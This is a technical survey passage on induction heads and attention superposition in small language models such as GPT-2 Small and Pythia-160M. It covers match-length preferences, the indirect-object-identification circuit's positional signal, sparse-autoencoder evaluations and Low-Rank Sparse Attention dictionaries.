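| Head 20.6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Head 19.17 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| Head 22.29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Of the 107 heads with a ratio of at least 3 for one-token matches, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches. Five showed little change, and one responded less strongly to longer matches. The size of this effect varies widely between heads. A second matching token multiplies the ratio by 8.5 in Head 18.0 but only by 2.4 in Heads 19.17 and 22.29. A third raises the ratio much less and sometimes lowers it. These results support the idea that induction heads in real models respond more strongly to longer matches, but the heads look more like a continuum than two distinct types.

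The survey could have missed some specialists, because a head that never responded to one-token matches would not be among the 107. Head 5.1 would probably have qualified, since even 0.05 of a head's attention is more than a typical distant token receives. Oskin also didn't remove any heads, so the ratios don't measure how much these preferences affect the model's predictions.

Match length only partly determines where such heads attend. Oskin compared 16 heads that copy from earlier occurrences of the current token with a rule that always picks the occurrence with the longest match. The heads and the rule chose the same occurrence about half the time, and the rule gave only a little over half of the heads' improvement in predicting the model's output. When the heads were right and the rule was wrong, the token before the heads' chosen occurrence usually differed from the token before the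 current one, and the chosen occurrence often came from the same scene of the novel.

Other recent work mentions multi-token matching but doesn't compare heads by prefix length. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) examines which continuation a head should attend to when a token has appeared earlier with several different ones, and cites Akyürek and colleagues (2024), who reported heads that match two tokens. The mathematical accounts are more precise, but their evidence comes from proofs and artificial data.

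### How much of the redundancy this explains

The experiments show that two heads with the same label in the same layer respond differently to the same text, but don't explain why GPT-2 Small needs both. In the circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues, a single head already gives more attention to longer matches.

The model may use two induction heads because a single head's attention can't exceed 1. Head 5.5 already gives about 0.7 of its attention to a one-token match, which leaves little room for a stronger response to longer matches. A second head that becomes active mainly after long matches could provide that response. In the illustration above, the two heads' combined attention to the right token is 1.00 after one match, 1.63 after two and 1.92 after three. Head 5.5's direct contribution to the logit stays flat while Head 5.1's rises, which fits this account. But a single head like 5.1 with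 larger output weights could also strengthen the prediction as the match gets longer, so the model may not need a second head.

Testing whether the heads are redundant requires removing each one and measuring what the model loses, which none of the four tests did. If the heads have separate functions, removing Head 5.5 should mainly hurt predictions after one-token matches, and removing Head 5.1 should mainly hurt predictions after longer ones. If either removal has little effect, the heads could still be redundant in practice despite their different attention patterns, or other heads could be compensating, as Singh and colleagues warn.

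The tests also leave out the other induction heads that the survey of GPT-2 Small identified, including 6.9 and 7.10. Prefix length might separate these too, but a distinction between short and long matches can't by itself account for more than a hundred heads in Mistral-7B. Some of the others may differ in what counts as a match. Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts. In its experiments, disabling 32 token-copying heads made several language models paraphrase a passage they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The remaining heads evidently still carried the passage's meaning but could not fully replace the ones that copy its exact wording.

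## What induction layers write besides the next token

An induction head can help a model predict the right token without directly raising that token's logit, if a later head reads its output. A well-studied case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", but plain induction at the final "to" would predict "the", which followed the earlier "to".

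In their 2023 paper *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the heads that GPT-2 Small uses for this task. They found that later heads rely on a "positional signal" from the induction heads, but did not work out what it contains. Kissane and colleagues used their SAEs to look for the signal and concluded that it records whether the repeated name first came before or after "and".

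### The known circuit

In the last step, name mover heads such as 9.6 and 9.9 attend from the final "to" to an earlier name and copy it. They copy "Mary" rather than "John" because of information from earlier layers. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads such as 3.0 and induction heads such as 5.5 and 6.9 write a signal that the name is repeated. S-inhibition heads such as 8.6 then attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and copy this signal to the "to" position, where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to the first "John".

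Only one token matches in this task, because different tokens precede the two occurrences of "John". This may be why the circuit includes Head 5.5 but not the long-prefix Head 5.1.

The information about the repeat has two parts. One identifies the name, and the other, the positional signal, helps to locate its first occurrence. The positional signal could encode where that occurrence is in the text, how far back it is, or whether it was the first or second name. To separate these possibilities, researchers use prompts with the names in both orders:

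| Usual label | Start of the prompt | Repeated name | Token after the first "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABA | "When John and Mary went" | Before "and" | "and" |
| ABBA | "When Mary and John went" | After "and" | "went" |

From the second "John", an induction head attends to the token in the last column.

### Three features at the repeated name

Kissane and colleagues first looked at layer 5. They replaced its output at the second "John" with the SAE's reconstruction plus the error term, so that the model's predictions stay the same until someone removes a feature. They then set one feature at a time to zero and measured the drop in the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name:

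$$\Delta_i = \text{LD}(z) - \text{LD}\big(z - f_i(z)\, d_i\big)$$

Hundreds of features were active at this position in at least one prompt, but only three of them lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. For scale, the average logit difference was about 3.3 on similar prompts in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025). Removing the error term had little effect compared with removing these three features.

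Features 7515 and 27535 mattered most on BABA prompts, and feature 44256 on ABBA prompts. All three responded to repeated tokens in the passages where they were most active. The first two seemed to respond only when the token had come before "and" earlier in the text, and the third only when it had come after. The same three stood out when the researchers removed features only from the values that the S-inhibition heads read. This second experiment ties the features to the known circuit, whereas the first also affected everything else that reads layer 5.

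Removing one feature at a time can miss features that compensate for each other's removal. Feature 3047, which also responds to repeated tokens that came after "and", did not pass the threshold, but the researchers found it when they used pairs of features to explain a name mover's attention.

The two BABA features may be ordinary induction features for "and". Induction predicts "and" when a token that earlier came before "and" appears again, so an ordinary induction feature for "and" would be active in the same places. If the two features also promote "and", later heads may be using a normal induction prediction to locate the name. This can't explain the ABBA feature, because there the induction head attends to "went".

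The researchers found similar features in two other layers by the same procedure, without looking for a link to "and". Layer 6 has two features for repeated tokens that came before "and", one of which responds only to names. Layer 3 has feature 7803, which the paper describes inconsistently. The main description places "and" or "or" after the earlier copy, but in the example passages it comes before. The examples are more plausible, since the layer's duplicate-token head, 3.0, attends to the earlier copy itself, and the vector there can't contain information about later tokens.

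### Changing the prompt instead of the features

The researchers then tested their explanation without the SAE. They ran the model on an altered prompt, took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the name, and copied them into a run on the original prompt. If the altered prompt produces the same signal, the model should still prefer the correct name. The share of the logit difference that survives is

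$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{copied}} - \text{LD}_{\text{zero}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $\text{LD}_{\text{zero}}$ is the logit difference after setting those outputs to zero.

The first altered prompt used random new names, with filler text added at the start to shift every position and between the two occurrences of the repeated name to change their distance. It kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". 93% of the logit difference remained, so the signal depends little on absolute position or distance, and the identity of the name contributes little through these two layers.

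But this prompt also kept the order of the names, so the signal could still mean "first name" or "second name". To rule that out, the researchers changed only "and" to "alongside". If order were all that mattered, nearly the whole logit difference should have survived, but only 43.6% did. They repeated the test with other replacements:

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference preserved |
|---|---|
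| "plus" | 67.8% |
| "with" | 46.9% |
| "alongside" | 43.6% |
| Comma | 34.5% |
| "besides" | 33.2% |
| "including" | 28.9% |

The average is 42%, so "alongside" is typical. These results are good evidence that "and" matters, but not that position relative to "and" is the whole signal. "Plus", the closest in meaning to "and", preserves more than twice as much as "including". The model may use a broader class of linking words, which would fit the layer 3 feature's response to "or". Some of what survives may also be a weaker signal about order.

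As with loss recovered, the zero baseline inflates these percentages, so part of the 43.6% may be unrelated to position. A better baseline would be a prompt with the names in the opposite order, which supplies the wrong signal and leaves the rest intact.

Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that Keith Wynroe independently made related observations about the role of "and". In parallel work, Ge and colleagues also found "and" features on this task.

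### Which layers the SAEs reconstruct well enough

To check whether the SAEs preserve the information needed for this task, Kissane and colleagues replaced each layer's attention output with its reconstruction, this time without the error term. They recorded the logit difference and the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's whole next-token distribution changed.

The logit difference stayed about the same in layers 1 to 6 but fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in the last few layers, but the relatively high KL divergence there suggests that the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions. The researchers suspect that these SAEs lack features for the negative name movers, heads such as 10.7 that normally lower the correct name's logit. Replacing several layers at once showed the same pattern. The reconstructions worked for the layers with induction heads and previous-token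 heads but not for layer 0 and the later layers, so the researchers could not trace the whole circuit through features.

They suggest that the middle layers use general features such as "this token is a repeat", while later layers need a separate feature for each name. There are many such features and each is rarely active, so an SAE has few examples to learn them from. This explanation is plausible but untested. It may also apply to layer 0, even though that layer's SAE recovers more of the loss on ordinary text than any other layer's. Makelov and colleagues found that almost all the SAE features of layer 0's duplicate-token heads concern particular repeated names.

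### Comparison with supervised features

Makelov and colleagues compared SAE features with features they built from known properties of each prompt: the correct name (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They approximated a head's activation on prompt $p$ as

$$a(p) \approx \bar a + u_{\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{S}(p)} + u_{\text{Pos}(p)}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation over all prompts. The vector for "the correct name is Mary" is the average over prompts with that answer, minus $\bar a$. These supervised features reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task. They also allowed precise edits, since subtracting one vector and adding another changes a single property.

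Makelov and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the heads in the circuit, some on IOI prompts and others on web text. Standard L1 SAEs trained on IOI prompts preserved the information needed for the task, but those trained on web text did not. This failure may be compatible with the good reconstructions in layers 5 and 6, which also came from SAEs trained on web text. Makelov and colleagues replaced the induction and duplicate-token heads together, and that group includes heads in layer 0, where the other SAEs also failed. Between 20% and 90% of the features in their web-text SAEs were also dead.

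They then tested whether SAE features allow edits as precise as the supervised ones. Each edit removed one feature and added another, to bring the activation closer to that of a prompt with, for example, the names in the other order. An edit counted as correct if the model predicted the same token as it did with the real activation from that other prompt. The researchers also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by replacing the whole activation.

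Gated SAEs (another newer design) and TopK SAEs came close to the supervised features, while the L1 SAEs did much worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), had concluded that SAEs controlled the model less successfully than supervised features. The newer designs changed that conclusion, but only for SAEs trained on IOI prompts. The TopK SAEs also had exactly three active features per activation, matching the three properties. Finding the signal with an SAE trained on ordinary text is harder.

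SAEs fail in two ways on the queries of Head 10.0, a name mover, and these failures help to explain why. The order of the names has only two possible values, but SAEs split it into ten or more features, each active on a small group of prompts with nothing obvious in common. In a toy model with two clusters of data, an SAE with 1,000 features could reach a lower loss than the ideal two-feature solution, even with unlimited data. This kind of splitting could be why Kissane and colleagues found two features for BABA prompts in layer 5.

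In the other failure, the SAEs learned features for up to 85% of the correct names but at most 10% of the repeated names. Both kinds of information mattered about equally to the prediction, but the vectors for correct names were slightly longer. When the researchers shortened those vectors, the SAEs learned more features for repeated names. An SAE can evidently miss a signal because a slightly stronger one occurs with it. This could also contribute to the poor results in later layers.

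This study finds the positional signal where Kissane and colleagues did, but can't confirm what it encodes. The SAEs for Heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 and for the duplicate-token head in layer 3 all have positional features. The features for 5.5 and 5.8 are active when the correct name comes first. But all three prompt templates join the names with "and", so a feature for "second name" would look identical to a feature for "name after 'and'".

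### Head 5.5 in a weight decomposition

Cao and colleagues applied their weight decomposition of GPT-2 Small to the same task, using one ABBA prompt in which Head 5.5 attends from the second "John" to "went". The components that contributed most to this attention were one in the query matrix, active on names, and one in the key matrix, active on tokens after names. Deleting both from the weights removed the induction pattern.

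This pair can't fully explain where the head attends, because "and" also follows a name, "Mary". Something else must make the head attend more to "went", and the researchers acknowledge that they found no component specific to tokens after "John".

The general induction component in the head's output contributes strongly to two components in Head 8.6's value matrix that respond to names and pronouns, especially repeated ones. This matches the route Kissane and colleagues found from the induction heads into the values of the S-inhibition heads.

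The two accounts differ on what information it carries. Cao and colleagues report no component tied to "and". This is only weak evidence against the "and" explanation, since a single prompt can't show whether a component depends on "and", on order, or on neither. Their account also doesn't explain how the name movers get the position to avoid, since a component that only detects repetition can't provide it. The name's identity could provide it, but replacing both names had little effect in the earlier test. Either another component carries the positional signal, or "induction" is too broad a label for this one. Comparing this component's activation on ABBA and BABA prompts would be a simple way to find out.

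### A second task

Makelov and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1712 to the year 17". The next number should be above 12, whereas induction would repeat "12". They used SAEs trained on this task to edit the outputs of seven heads, including the induction heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10. When they exchanged two features to represent a different starting year, the model made the prediction expected for that year 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit.

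This suggests that the induction heads supply the starting year and that later layers use it to favour larger numbers. But the experiment changed all seven heads together, so it doesn't show how much the induction heads contribute. Unlike in the IOI task, the repeated text is several tokens long ("the year 17"), and the heads involved include the long-prefix Head 5.1.

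## What it means for heads to share a feature

In layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both contribute to the induction feature for the hyphen. Many other features in attention-output SAEs also have large slices in more than one head. This may be due to attention superposition, the hypothesis that a layer implements more units of attention than it has heads, with each unit spread over several heads. If that is right, studying induction heads one at a time could be misleading, because some of what they compute would make sense only in combination. But more ordinary arrangements can also produce features shared across heads.

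### The definition and three look-alikes

A unit of attention consists of an attention pattern $A^u$, which determines the tokens it connects, and a matrix $W^u$, which determines what it copies between them. If the rows of $X$ are the residual-stream vectors, an idealised layer with $N$ units computes

$$\sum_{u=1}^{N} A^u X W^u$$

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* lists two things to expect under superposition: a unit spans several heads, and a head contains several units. Both would also be true of three heads that each do the same two jobs in full. A strict definition therefore also requires interference, meaning that each head's output mixes parts of several units and is ambiguous on its own, and the other heads' outputs resolve the ambiguity.

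Redundant heads do the same job, and any one of them would be enough. Heads can also split a job. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), a model with three heads learned to add five-digit numbers, and each head had a distinct attention pattern. When the model had four heads, two of them had matching patterns, but removing either one increased the loss. The two heads seem to have shared one task, with their outputs added together.

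With only two heads, the addition model still worked, but a single head attended to several kinds of token pairs, which makes it polysemantic. Luger and colleagues point out that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron always writes along one direction, so if it is active on both Korean text and academic citations, later layers need other neurons to distinguish the two, which is superposition by definition. A head in GPT-2 Small writes in 64 dimensions, so it can use perpendicular directions for unrelated tasks, and later layers can read each one without using other heads. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether their head with three tasks (line breaks, long words and years) also involves superposition.

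A head has limited attention as well as limited output dimensions. It has one attention pattern per token, with weights that sum to 1, so two jobs that apply at the same token compete for attention even if their outputs never overlap.

The SAE can also make heads appear to share a feature. Suppose Head A and Head B write different signals that almost always occur together, each with strength 1. Two separate features would have a total activation of 2. One feature pointing along both signals reconstructs the pair equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so its L1 penalty is lower. Merging also helps a TopK SAE reduce its reconstruction error, because the combined feature takes up one of the $K$ places instead of two. The SAE may therefore merge the signals even if later layers use them for different purposes.

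### Five units in two heads

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic described a toy model in which they knew the true units in advance. They generated random OV weights for five units and kept them fixed. Each training example had a random residual stream and a random attention pattern for each unit. Most entries in the patterns and the OV weights were zero. The target was the output of all five units, with negative values set to zero:

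$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u=1}^{5} A^u X W^u\Big)$$

The model had to produce this output with two heads. It received the five patterns and learned a matrix $M$ with two rows and five columns, which it used to combine both the patterns and the OV weights:

$$\tilde A^h = \sum_u M_{hu} A^u, \qquad \tilde W^h = \sum_u M_{hu} W^u$$

Let $m_u$ be column $u$ of $M$. Multiplying out gives the model's output before the ReLU:

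$$\sum_{h=1}^{2} \tilde A^h X \tilde W^h = \sum_{u,v} (m_u \cdot m_v)\; A^u X W^v$$

The terms with $u = v$ are the correct ones, and they have full strength if each column has length 1. The other terms are interference, in which information moves along one unit's pattern but passes through another unit's weights. This interference would disappear if all five columns were at right angles to each other, but a plane contains at most two such directions.

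Suppose the columns form a regular pentagon and only unit 1 is active. The model computes the correct output, plus 0.31 times what each of the two neighbouring units would write from the same source token, and −0.81 times what each of the other two would write. If these four units' outputs would be positive, the ReLU removes the −0.81 terms wherever nothing else is present, but the 0.31 terms remain as errors. No arrangement avoids such errors, because among any five directions in a plane, two are at most 72 degrees apart.

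Sparsity limits the damage from interference between units. With sparse attention patterns, few units are active between the same two tokens. With sparse OV weights, each unit writes to only a few entries of the output, so interference mostly falls on entries that the active unit leaves at zero, where the ReLU can remove it if it is negative. With dense weights, it would fall on the same entries as the correct output and distort them. Consistent with this, the researchers saw little sign of superposition when the OV weights were dense, but when the weights were sparse, the five columns formed a geometric arrangement much like those in earlier toy models of features in superposition.

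The model shows that heads could store units this way, but it leaves out much of what real heads do. It is given its attention patterns instead of computing them. Its matrix can contain negative numbers, which produce negative attention, something a softmax never does. It also applies a ReLU directly to the attention output, which in a transformer is first added to the residual stream.

### Heads that cancel or complete each other

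Researchers at Anthropic first proposed the idea in May 2023, using a different task. They trained small one-layer transformers on rules such as "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A head that attends to 0 copies the same information from it whether the current token is 1 or 2, so it can't make both predictions. When there were more rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads, which the researchers interpreted as superposition.

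Two months later, researchers at Anthropic reported that two heads are enough for a large number of these rules, with no error. The first head always attends to the current token and writes the prediction that would be right if 0 had occurred. The second attends to 0 if it is there and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. With invented numbers, the heads contribute the following to the logit of 4 when the current token is 1:

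| | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 occurred earlier | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 did not occur | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The models always had enough heads. The two heads implement a condition together, without interference. Trained models are less cleanly divided, with each head handling some of the rules, but the researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* uses a task in which the correct output depends on two earlier tokens, each between 1 and 4, and is different for every pair. One of the model's two heads learned to attend to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other learned the reverse order. If the tokens are 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3 and promotes the outputs for pairs containing 3, except (2, 3), because it would have attended to 2 if 2 were present. The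 second head attends to 4 and promotes the outputs for pairs containing 4, except (1, 4), so the output for (3, 4) is the only one that both heads promote.

Two heads cooperate in this example, but one head with at least four dimensions can solve the task. Given two different tokens, it could attend equally to both and promote every pair containing either one. The correct pair contains both tokens, so it would get twice the support of any other.

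*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that a model with enough heads uses a separate pair for each regression task, one with positive and one with negative weights. Two tasks would therefore take four heads, but when the model had only three, one of them served as the negative head for the first task and the positive head for the second. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives preliminary evidence of superposition under much tighter limits, in a small transformer that had to handle 12,800 classes with eight heads of eight dimensions each.

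### Why the autoencoder has to cover the whole layer

An SAE trained on one head can't recover a unit defined by what it writes across several heads. Suppose unit 1 writes $p$ in Head A and $q$ in Head B, while unit 2 writes $p$ in Head A and $r$ in Head B. An SAE trained on Head A would have a feature for $p$ that is active in two unrelated situations, which Head A's output can't distinguish. An SAE trained on the concatenated z can have one feature for $(p, q)$ and another for $(p, r)$, because its encoder also receives Head B's output.

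The encoder can also add up weak evidence from several heads. If three heads each carry a signal of strength 1, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a signal of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. A unit that is hard to distinguish from noise in any one head can therefore be clear in the whole layer.

A joint SAE can learn a single feature for several heads because of superposition, because the heads are redundant, or because they write different signals that occur together. Shared features are therefore candidates for superposition, but the SAE alone can't identify which of these is the cause.

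### The "Which" feature

The first candidate that Kissane and colleagues studied closely was a feature from layer 1 of GELU-2L. It is active in questions that start with "Which" and promotes the question mark. To test this description, they wrote a program that marked the first ten tokens after each "Which", stopping early at punctuation. Strong activations matched the marked tokens well, but weak ones were less specific.

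They then used direct feature attribution over 10 million tokens to measure each head's contribution to the question feature. Three of the layer's eight heads each accounted for more than 10% of the squared contributions. For the "board" induction feature in the same dictionary, Head 1.6 alone accounted for 94%. Both features get most of their information from one kind of source token, but the question feature gets it through several heads, while the "board" feature gets almost all of it through one. "Which" tokens explained over half of the variance for the question feature, and over 95% when its activation was above 2.

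The top three heads all moved information mainly from "Which" tokens. In one text, the researchers also traced the feature back to the output of the first MLP at "Which", where a single feature for that word stood out. This suggests that the heads read much the same information.

Their attention patterns differed, though. In a passage with two instances of "Which", Head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent one and Head 1.3 about equally to both. The heads may also attend to "Which" for different reasons. For example, one might look for the first word of the sentence and another for the word after the last question mark. Kissane and colleagues therefore left open whether this was superposition, a term they found confusing and poorly defined.

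They suggested that heads may also share a role for redundancy. If every head has several roles, another role may sometimes interfere with the shared one. If three heads each failed this way 20% of the time, independently of one another, all three would fail together only 0.8% of the time. This redundancy would be useful even if the layer had plenty of room for every unit.

### From a shared feature to superposition

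The Lorsa paper, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, counts SAE features with contributions from several heads as evidence for superposition, provided that each feature has a single meaning. That condition is the first of four that the argument needs:

1. The feature corresponds to one thing that the model represents, and the SAE hasn't merged several signals.
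2. The heads carry out the same unit. They attend to the source token for the same reason and write parts of the same message.
3. No head's part is enough to identify the unit, because the same head writes much the same thing for other units.
4. The layer shares heads because it has more units than it could otherwise fit.

For the "Which" feature, the first condition is untested, and the different attention patterns cast doubt on the second. Nobody has reported a test of the third. The fourth doesn't follow from the dictionary having about 12,500 live features while the concatenated z has only 512 dimensions. That comparison concerns ordinary superposition, in which feature directions overlap, and this can happen within one head. The "board" feature, for example, overlaps with other induction features within Head 1.6 but barely depends on the other heads.

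The Lorsa paper also offers two weaker arguments from real models. One is that some heads are polysemantic, but this doesn't imply superposition if their roles use separate output directions. The other is that researchers have been unable to interpret over 90% of the heads in GPT-2. However, this figure comes from the survey of GPT-2 Small, which found several roles in most heads rather than failing to find any.

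The Lorsa paper also describes an induction unit for "you" in Pythia-160M, split almost equally between Heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both heads perform induction, so they may have the same function here.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

A good first test of whether heads share a feature is to remove them one at a time and in combination. *Gated Attention Blocks* applied this test to a four-head toy model trained on five of the rules from Anthropic's 2023 task. A rule counted as belonging to one head if the model still made the right prediction when the outputs of any combination of the other heads were set to zero. Four rules passed, while the fifth depended on all four heads. The researchers then trained a replacement layer with eight heads and a penalty for having several heads active between the same two tokens, and in this layer every rule had its own head.

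This shows that the method can untangle heads in a small model whose rules are known. It is less convincing as a test for superposition, because heads can also follow these rules by cancelling each other's outputs. The experiment also lacked a thorough comparison with an ordinary eight-head layer, so the extra heads alone might explain part of the result.

If one head could keep the "Which" feature active and the question mark probable without the others, the heads would probably be redundant. If removing any one of the three heads weakened the feature or made the question mark less probable, they could be in superposition or just dividing a task, like the two matching heads in the addition model. To tell these apart, researchers would have to look for texts without "Which" where a head writes nearly the same vector as it does for the feature. If such texts are common, and later layers need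 the other heads to distinguish them from texts with "Which", this would be strong evidence for superposition.

Checking the weights could help detect merged signals. Multiplying each head's slice of the feature by that head's block of the output matrix gives $W_O^h d_{i,h}$, the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. If these vectors are nearly parallel, the heads write the same thing, which is consistent with both redundancy and superposition. If they are nearly perpendicular, the SAE may have merged different signals. Removing each vector separately would show whether they affect different predictions.

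Editing the text could test whether the heads attend for the same reason. For instance, one could replace "Which" with another opening word or move it to the middle of the sentence. A head that attends to the first word would attend to the replacement, while a head that attends to the word "Which" would still attend to it in its new position.

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported significant evidence of superposition from a different kind of dictionary, but as of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept a behaviour that is hard to understand in any single head but clear when several are viewed together. They would also accept a feature hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. They exclude a known group of heads that jointly determine where to break a line,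 because each one is interpretable by itself. By that standard, the hyphen feature of Heads 5.1 and 5.5 doesn't qualify either, since both heads recognisably perform induction on their own.

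## Dictionaries that model how information moves between tokens

An attention-output SAE receives a vector that the heads have already assembled from many source tokens. Its features are active only at the destination, such as the second "Harry", so researchers have to trace them back to the source. In 2025, two groups published dictionaries that model this movement of information. Each feature reads information at one token and writes it at another, following an attention pattern. Both groups also used their dictionaries to measure how many heads a feature uses.

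### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Lorsa, the method in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaces a whole attention layer with a much wider one. It takes the residual stream that enters the layer and learns to predict the layer's output, with the squared error as its loss. The computation has six steps:

1. Each Lorsa head computes queries and keys, as an ordinary head does. In Pythia-160M they have 64 dimensions, and groups of 64 Lorsa heads share the same query and key matrices.
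2. A softmax turns the match scores into attention weights $A^h_{ts}$.
3. The head reads a single number from each source token, $v^h_s = w_v^h \cdot x_s$.
4. It averages these numbers with the attention weights, which gives its activation $z^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{ts} v^h_s$.
5. At each token, the layer keeps the $K$ heads with the largest activations and sets the others to zero.
6. It multiplies each remaining activation by the head's output direction $w_o^h$ and adds up the results.

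A Lorsa head therefore has one direction and one activation per token, like an SAE feature. But its activation is a sum over source tokens weighted by a single attention pattern, so researchers can see which tokens the information came from without adding up contributions from several heads.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | 6K | 32K |
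| Separate sets of query and key matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active on a token | 64 | 128 |
| Weights in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Weights in the Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

Sharing the query and key matrices keeps the layer much smaller. In Pythia-160M, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a Lorsa head's value and output vectors contain 1,536 weights. Its share of the group's query and key matrices adds another 1,536. With its own matrices, each head would need almost 100,000 weights instead of 3,072. However, sharing means that a Lorsa head is not fully independent. A group of 64 is nearly the same as one ordinary head that writes to only a few of its 64 output directions at a time.

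The researchers would have preferred one-dimensional queries and keys too, but the reconstruction became much worse when they went below the original 64 dimensions. They suggest that induction may be one of the behaviours that need more than one dimension. Suppose a head has to match "with" to "with", "thank" to "thank" and "do" to "do". In one dimension, the query and key are single numbers, and the match score is their product. All three correct matches can have positive scores only if each token's query and key have the same sign. Two of the three tokens must then share a sign, so matching one of them to the other also gives a positive score.

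Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, but they may not differ much from the original ones. A Lorsa layer that learned its query and key matrices from random initialisation left 11.3% of the variance unexplained, compared with 12.4% when the researchers copied the original matrices and froze them. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original matrices lack, but the gap is small, and the original patterns are evidently enough for most of the reconstruction.

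### An induction head for "you"

The paper's most detailed example is a Lorsa head that performs induction for "you" in layer 5 of Pythia-160M. To describe it, the researchers trained SAEs on the layer's input and output and looked for the features that affect each part of the head. The head's value vector mainly reads features for "you" and "your" at the source token, and its output raises the logits of several variants of "you". Its queries depend on features for the current token X, which can be "with", "thank", "do" or another word that often comes before "you". Its keys depend on features for "the previous token is X" and "the current token is 'you'".

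At the second "thank" in a text that already contains "thank you", the head therefore attends to "you" and predicts it again. This is the standard induction mechanism, although nothing in Lorsa's training objective refers to induction. Unexpectedly, the keys also depend on the token being "you", whereas an ordinary induction head has to find whatever token followed the earlier "thank". Since 63 other Lorsa heads use the same attention pattern, this dependence would make most sense if they copied related words. The researchers say that heads in a group often have related functions, though they found no clear connection in some groups.

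This Lorsa head draws almost equally on the original Heads 5.0 and 5.7. This is surprising because Head 5.0 matters much more for induction in general. Path patching measured its effect on induction at 4.00, compared with 0.89 for Head 4.6 and 0.62 for Head 5.7. Head 5.7 may be unusually important for "you", or it may write a large vector there that has little effect on the prediction.

The paper asks why the model implements induction mostly with a single head but spreads other units across several. The path-patching scores match this description, but the "you" head does not.

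### How many original heads contribute

To find out how common such sharing is, the researchers computed each original head's contribution to every Lorsa head in Pythia-160M. They wrote the original head's output as a weighted sum of the Lorsa heads' outputs:

$$o^k \approx \sum_h c_{kh}\; z^h w_o^h$$

Here $o^k$ is the output of original head $k$, and $c_{kh}$ is its contribution to Lorsa head $h$. The Lorsa outputs generally aren't at right angles to each other, so a simple dot product would give the wrong weights. Because the original heads' outputs add up to nearly the same vector as the Lorsa heads' outputs, the contributions to each Lorsa head add up to about 1. The researchers averaged these contributions over more than a million tokens.

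They then counted the smallest number of original heads whose contributions together exceed 90%:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

The proportions showed no clear trend across layers. According to the paper's main text, about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread across several original heads, but by the distribution in the appendix, the share should be about half. The 25% figure would be right for Lorsa heads that need exactly two original heads, or for those that need three or more, so it may come from misreading one of these categories.

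The count also depends on the 90% threshold. A Lorsa head that gets 88% from one original head and 12% from another still counts as spread over two. A lower threshold would move some of these cases into the first row.

Even with a perfect threshold, the count would include features shared by redundant heads, and the "you" head may be one of these.

Initialisation may also matter. Most of the Lorsa heads in the first paper were inactive. Wang and colleagues found that their initialisation method, which keeps SAE features from dying, also sharply reduces the number of inactive Lorsa heads and improves reconstruction. They assign each group of Lorsa heads to one original head, copy its query and key matrices, and start the values and outputs in the subspaces that this head uses. But this could also favour solutions in which each Lorsa head stays close to one original head. Repeating the count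 on Lorsa layers trained in this way would show whether the half that needs several heads shrinks.

### Interpretability and reconstruction compared with SAEs

Lorsa was compared with attention-output SAEs of the same size in Pythia-160M. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each Lorsa head or SAE feature from eight passages that strongly activated it. It then used the explanation to predict activations on four other strongly activating passages and four random ones. In a separate test, it explained and predicted the contributions of source tokens. Scores were averaged over 100 heads or features.

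In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in 15. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one false difference in 24 tests, so a few of these differences are probably real. The two methods are about equally interpretable by this measure. Both scored lower in later layers, perhaps because GPT-4o has trouble with long-range patterns.

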